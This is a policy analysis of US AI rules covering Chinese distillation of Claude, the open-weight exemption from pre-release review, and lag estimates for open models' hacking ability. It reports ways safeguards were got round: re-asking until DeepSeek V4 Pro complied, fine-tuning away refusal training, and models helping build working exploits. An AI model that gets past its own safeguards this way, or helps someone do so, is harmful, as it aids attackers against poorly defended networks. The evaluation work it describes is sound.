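The argument about China depends on how Chinese AI companies make progress. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three of them, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and of using the answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale". Johnson says the US government believes the Chinese government implicitly encourages it.

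Distillation is not in itself illegal, and American developers use it on their own models to make cheaper versions. The Chinese companies are accused of breaking terms of service and hiding who they were. Reuters reported in November that, in talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each side has a motive for its claim, since the official is building a case for restrictions and the developers want credit for their own work.

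Anthropic's figures suggest that the answer varies by company. It attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. If exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), MiniMax collected about 65 billion tokens and DeepSeek about 750 million. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Worked answers from a leading model are far more useful for training, per token, than ordinary web pages, so 65 billion tokens could matter a lot in the last stages of training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less likely to explain much of its progress, unless Anthropic failed to detect many more.

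### When security lengthens a lead

A simple model shows why the share of copying matters. Suppose a Chinese company could match a new American model on its own *r* days after the American developer finishes it, or by copying it *k* days after its release. A rule holds back the release by *h* days, and better security adds *s* days to the time that copying takes. Counted from the release, the American lead is then the smaller of

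*r* − *h* and *k* + *s*

The table gives the lead in days, using invented values of 90 days for copying, 30 for the hold and 45 for the security gain.

| | No rule | Hold only | Security only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival needs 180 days on its own | 90 | 90 | 135 | 135 |
| The rival needs 100 days on its own | 90 | 70 | 100 | 70 |

If a rival mostly copies, the hold doesn't shorten the lead, because the rival also has to wait for the release. Security then adds 45 days to the lead. If the rival is nearly as good on its own, the hold shortens the lead by 20 days, and security can't recover them. A security requirement without a hold lengthens the lead in both cases. The claim that rules would hand the lead to China is therefore a much weaker objection to a duty to guard weights and detect distillation than to a licence.

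The model leaves out theft before release. A thief who takes the weights on the day training ends doesn't have to wait, and a hold gives thieves 30 more days to steal weights that nobody else has. The model also ignores the downsides of security, such as the customers whom identity checks would put off. The gain of 45 days could also be too high, because Anthropic was already trying to keep these companies out when they opened their accounts.

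### Whether delay compounds

Supporters of speed reasonably reply that a small delay can grow. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argues that this is because progress is exponential.

A delay compounds only if it also pushes back the start of the next model. Exponential growth alone does not make it compound. If two countries' models both double in ability every six months, a country that loses 30 days now will still be 30 days behind where it would have been five years later. Suppose a company releases a model every 90 days, leads a rival that works independently by 90 days, and must wait 30 days for officials to review each model before release. If it trains the next model during the review, every release comes 30 days late and the lead settles at 60 days. If it has to wait for each release before starting the next model, its cycle grows to 120 days and the lead is gone after three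 models.

A developer under the June order is close to the first case. It loses some revenue and customer feedback during the review, but its researchers can still use the model, which is their best tool. The SAFE AI Act is closer to the second case, since it would require testing before internal use. If strong models speed up work on their successors, delaying internal use would also delay every later model. But testing before internal use is also the rule most likely to have caught the model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

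Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment and register a generative AI service before offering it to the public, and 302 services had done so by the end of 2024. Sacks's warning that China would not accept the same constraints is therefore only partly right. Chinese officials care a good deal about political content, and a company can keep training its models or publish their weights abroad while it waits. But Chinese developers closed much of the gap with American ones under these rules, which suggests that a review before release need not stop a country's progress.

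The lead also protects less than its size suggests. Johnson notes that cheaper Chinese models can sometimes outperform stronger ones, because users can afford to run them for much longer on the same task. A criminal doesn't need the best model to attack a hospital that has not installed last year's patches. By the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's estimate in December, the lead gives the United States about three months to secure American systems. That is twice the median time to patch, but many organisations never finish patching. Sultan (2026) reported in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* that attackers were still getting in through older flaws.

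## Why open-weight models are exempt from pre-release testing, and what follows

The federal government asks to test the most capable closed American models before release. It reportedly makes no such request of American companies that publish their weights, although nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. The lag between closed and open-weight models determines how long defenders have before anyone can download a model that hacks as well as today's best closed ones.

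### Where the exemption comes from

Executive Order 14409 contains no exemption for open-weight models. Its text in the Federal Register refers to "AI models" throughout, and its clause against compulsory licensing covers their "publication", so the drafters may well have had open weights in mind. But the procedure suits closed models better, because the government's 30-day period comes before a release to "trusted partners", a stage that a developer can skip by posting its weights online.

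The exemption became public on 4 August, the day officials went through the unpublished framework with AI companies. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal story *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the review would cover only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking ability. Three people familiar with the policy gave POLITICO a similar account (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Both stories rely on anonymous sources and appeared within a day of the meeting, so they may share some sources. The exemption is probably real, but its exact terms remain uncertain.

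Because no company has to undergo the review, "exempt" in practice means that open-weight developers face less pressure to take part. Industry executives told the Journal that a company with a covered closed model would take a risk by skipping the review, whereas officials apparently do not expect open-weight developers to participate.

The exemption may be temporary. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American reports, says open-weight models might face review later if their abilities increased sharply. Ten days after the meeting, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

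Nothing made public since then shows that officials have ended the exemption. When the White House announced its accord with six AI companies on 29 September, the vice president praised working with companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models, signed the accord and so promised an outside audit of its controls, which is different from a government test of each model. In mid-October, according to Conner, nobody outside could yet say which models the framework covers. That month, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations listed open-weight security among the priorities for the White House task force (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

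### Other gaps in the review

Open-weight models are not the only ones that the government's review misses.

| Outside the review | Reason | Who may still examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign models, open or closed | The framework reportedly covers American models | CAISSI, usually after release |
| Closed American models below the state of the art | The reported test is state-of-the-art hacking ability | CAISSI, if the company has an agreement with it |
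| Models that a company uses only internally | The 30 days lead up to a release | California, which receives summaries of the risks |
| Dangers other than hacking | The benchmarks measure only hacking | CAISSI, under its agreements |

The second gap could be larger than it looks. According to Ramkumar, the review will probably cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but SpaceX (which owns xAI) and Meta might not have to take part. His sources also expected companies and officials to disagree about what counts as state of the art.

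If officials take "state of the art" literally, the threshold rises every time a better model appears. A closed American model that hacks as well as Mythos 5, which officials forced offline in June, could now fall below the threshold and avoid review. It would still be as dangerous to a hospital as Mythos 5 was then. A fixed threshold would prevent this, but it would cover more models each year.

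Weaker models can also partly compensate by being cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the cost of running long simulated attacks. One run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a less capable open-weight model from China. An attacker could therefore make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, seven attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. Repeated failures would set off alarms in a well-defended network, but many networks have no one monitoring them.

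### The case for the exemption

The White House has not published its reasons for the exemption, but its wider policy suggests that one is to give the world an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that open models could become global standards in business and research, and that the United States should therefore have leading ones. Chinese companies now make the most capable open-weight models. CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found that they were contributing to a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese AI, and that their security shortcomings and censorship could pose risks to users (CAISI). A company that builds its products on an American model avoids some of those risks.

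The administration's support for open models has limits, though. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August the administration left them off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security. A review of up to 30 days is also unlikely to drive many customers to Chinese models. The Chinese developer Z.ai itself held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August because of the model's hacking ability.

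A second reason for the exemption is that small developers, such as university laboratories and start-ups, may have no lawyers, secure facility or staff with the security clearance to talk to the NSA. But a threshold based on hacking ability would already exempt nearly all of them, because few can afford to train a model that reaches it. The American companies most likely to publish such a model include Nvidia and Amazon, which can afford a review.

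Supporters can also point out that anyone can test published weights. Outside researchers don't need the developer's permission, can repeat each other's experiments and can examine the model's internals, which a closed developer rarely allows. AISI relies on this access for some of its safety research. Publication may well be a better way to find problems than a secret review by one agency, but the tests begin after publication, when the developer can no longer do much about the results.

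The best argument for the exemption is that open-weight models trail closed ones. By the time an open model reaches a given level of hacking ability, the government has normally seen a closed model with the same ability, and defenders have had some warning. The strength of this argument depends on how long the lag is and how much more dangerous the ability becomes once anyone can download a model that has it.

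### What publication makes permanent

The model's training to refuse harmful requests is the only one of a closed developer's safeguards that comes with the weights, and users can undo it. They can train the model further on examples in which it complies, which takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to build it. Often this isn't necessary. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times. GLM-5.2, the version before the one that Z.ai delayed, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the safety non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

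Good results on refusals would therefore be weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, but warned that anyone running the model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards, however well those safeguards perform in tests.

Officials also lose their powers over a model once its weights are published. The restrictions they put on Anthropic and OpenAI in June would not work on weights already on thousands of computers, and American export rules generally do not apply to software that its owner has published for anyone to download.

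Testing a model before publication gives its developer more options. The developer could wait while software makers repair the flaws that the model finds, publish a smaller version, or retrain the model without the material that gave it a dangerous skill. Retraining is more promising for biology than for hacking, since the ability to find and fix a bug includes most of what is needed to exploit one. The government asks for tests of models that developers could still correct after release, but exempts open-weight models, where a mistake would be permanent.

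### How far open-weight models trail

Testers estimate how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding the earliest closed model that scored about as well and counting the months between the two releases. AISI did this in July with 70 short hacking tasks, giving each model five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives less weight to the second result because it had fewer simulated networks to test on.

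The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its estimates for hacking and overall ability. Raschka's December estimates cover only overall ability.

| Source and date | What it measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, several kinds of ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January, overall | 4 months |
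| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, overall | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, overall | About 6 months |

How far open models appear to lag depends heavily on the test. On CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known vulnerabilities, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which would mean no lag. But Z.ai had trained the model on hacking tasks and chose which scores to publish, so Epoch AI's broader measure is a better guide. Other tests have shown longer lags. According to *how far behind are open models*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Kimi K2 performed about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet when METR tested it in November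 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was then nine months old.

It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's July figure was lower than the six to ten months it had measured for models released through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in overall ability rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In December, AISI concluded in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the lag in hacking ability had stayed roughly the same since July.

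Even if open-weight models stay the same number of months behind closed ones, the models anyone can download still become more dangerous. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot published the weights for anyone to download in November, about five months after American officials forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 offline. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

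### What government testers found

CAISSI has no power over Chinese developers, but it has tested several of their open-weight models. It finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published a summary nine days later. Like AISI, CAISSI found that the model's hacking ability was similar to Opus 4.6's. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop working attacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of the American models CAISSI used for comparison.

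The next test, of Moonshot's Kimi K3, came before the weights were public. Moonshot released the model on 16 July as a service it hosted itself, and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment on 23 July (CAISI). They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and the same simulated company network as before. The network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

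| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws used to take full control of the target | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was well behind, but it finished the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. CAISI and AISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and had a path deliberately built in for the attacker, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-run bank. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

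The testers had disabled the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. That makes the comparison of skill fair, but it understates the practical difference, because ordinary customers of those companies would face the safeguards and users of Kimi K3 would not.

The public has better government evidence about the hacking ability of Chinese open-weight models than of American ones. NIST's list of the centre's recent work includes DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models, but no entry names an American open-weight model. This may reflect where the most capable open models come from, or the centre may test American ones privately.

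### How much time early access gives defenders

These lags can be used to estimate how much a head start helps defenders. Suppose a closed model is released to the public after a government review, and trusted partners such as banks and software makers have access for the 30 days before release. This assumption favors the current system, because the June order gives those 30 days to the government, and partners get access afterwards. Suppose also that an untested open-weight model matches the closed model *L* days after the closed model's public release. Defenders with early access then have *L* + 30 days to prepare, while everyone else has *L* days.

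Epoch AI estimates that, for hacking, the open model arrives 180 to 210 days after the closed one, counting 30 days to a month. Raschka estimates that, overall, the best Chinese open model arrives after about 90 days and the best American one after about 180.

Repairs use up much of that time. Suppose a defender finds a flaw on the first day, the software's maker takes 52 days to fix it (the average Google's Project Zero recorded in 2021), and the defender takes another 43 days to install the patch (the median in Verizon's study). The table shows how many days before the open model's arrival this 95-day repair would be finished. A negative number means the repair comes too late.

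| Lag of the open model | Extra time from early access | Days to spare without early access | Days to spare with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14% | 115 | 145 |
| 6 months | 17% | 85 | 115 |
| 4 months | 25% | 25 | 55 |
| 3 months | 33% | −5 | 25 |
| 2 months | 50% | −35 | −5 |
| 1 month | 100% | −65 | −35 |

As the lag shrinks, the 30 days of early access become a larger share of the time available, but they change the outcome only when the lag is between 65 and 95 days. If the lag is longer, this defender finishes in time without early access, and if it is shorter, the repair is late even with it. Epoch AI's hacking estimate is well above that range, and Raschka's figure of three months falls inside it.

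Many organisations patch more slowly than this defender, so a six-month lag does not make the country safe. Attackers who get past the closed model's safeguards can also misuse it from the day it appears.

The same arithmetic gives a rough price for the exemption. Suppose officials asked American open-weight developers to wait 30 days for a test. If a Chinese open model matches the closed one after *C* days and an American open model would do so after *A* days, the first downloadable equivalent arrives after the smaller of

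*C* and *A* + 30

With Raschka's figures, *C* is 90 and *A* is 180. The first equivalent arrives after 90 days whether or not the American developer waits, so testing gives defenders no extra time. If the two countries' figures were swapped, the first equivalent would arrive after 120 days instead of 90, and every defender would gain 30 days, including the rural hospital that never became a trusted partner. If the Chinese model then came only ten days after the American one, the gain would be ten days.

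Defenders therefore lose little time because of the exemption while Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, but they would lose more if the administration achieved its aim of putting American companies ahead. Raschka's figures measure overall ability, so the comparison could be different for hacking. Besides delaying a release, a test might also reveal a danger that no earlier model had.

### Testing by ability and releasing in stages

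The simplest remedy is to use one threshold for every American model, however its developer plans to release it. The June order would allow this as written. For open-weight models, testers would have to assume that users will remove the safeguards, and would therefore have to test a version trained to comply with every request.

OpenAI did something like this before it published two open-weight models in August 2025. It trained a version to be as dangerous as possible at hacking and biology, and concluded that even this version stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk. It had earlier postponed the release to run more safety tests. An American company can evidently test an open-weight model before release and still publish it, though OpenAI earned most of its money elsewhere and could wait.

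A larger problem is that the order requires no response to a bad result, so a developer could publish the weights the next day. For a review of open-weight models to be useful, the developer would at least need to promise to delay publication while it discusses the findings with the government. A binding rule could make that promise enforceable, but based on the figures above, it would gain little time if it bound only American companies.

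Chinese developers have already tried one remedy, staged release, in which the developer first offers the model as a service on its own machines, or to chosen partners, and publishes the weights later. Z.ai gave selected security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3 during its two-week delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting flaws.

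Two weeks is short, since CAISI needed 22 days to assess GLM-5.2. But even 11 days allowed the British and American testers of Kimi K3 to publish their findings while Moonshot could still have changed its plans. With a longer first stage, the developer would lose some customers who want to run the model themselves. The public would lose less, because most people could use the hosted version in the meantime.

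Testing after release is the easiest of these remedies to arrange and does the least to prevent harm. Defenders can learn from it what attackers can now do, and officials can use it to measure the lag. Faster results would make it more useful. The summary on GLM-5.2 came out 31 days after the weights, when anyone who wanted to misuse the model could already have downloaded it.

### How open-model developers reply

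Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a gain for defenders. The company argued that attackers can already reach the open-source software on which much of the internet depends, so the world "must also have an open shield". Axios reports that Z.ai claims GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, some of them in the core of the Linux operating system, and that it has offered to scan the code of open-source projects. Hugging Face's experience in July supports the argument, because it turned to GLM-5.2 after the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests.

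That is a drawback of closed models, and a register of trusted users would only partly remove it, because an organisation under attack can't wait weeks for approval. But Hugging Face needed a public model, not a brand-new one, so delaying release by a month or two would have preserved most of the benefit. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were out.

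Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a different argument in 2024, when his company was the leading American publisher of open weights. He wrote that open models should be safer because more people can inspect them, and that closing them would not keep them from China, whose spies could steal the weights anyway. The public record on weight security gives little reason to doubt the claim about theft. But a government that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, while publication also gives the model to criminals who could not have stolen it.

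Open-model developers can fairly say that some of their critics have a commercial interest. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art. OpenAI makes most of its money from closed models that compete with open-weight ones. That is a reason to rely more on AISI's tests than on Brockman's warning. But AISI, which has no products to sell, also considers the risk of misuse from such models persistent and irreversible.

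### Defences that work against any model

No American release rule applies to a model that a Chinese company publishes. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that arguing over who may use the best closed models matters less and less. That June, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks.

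If the lag is still several months, Uren goes too far, because limits on closed models give defenders that time. But it helps only if defenders use it, and some of the work has little to do with AI policy. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already visible in Firefox's public code but had not yet reached users in an update. An attacker with a downloaded model could therefore strike before users could install the fixes. Browser makers could close that gap by shipping updates sooner after the code changes, or by keeping security fixes private until the update is ready.
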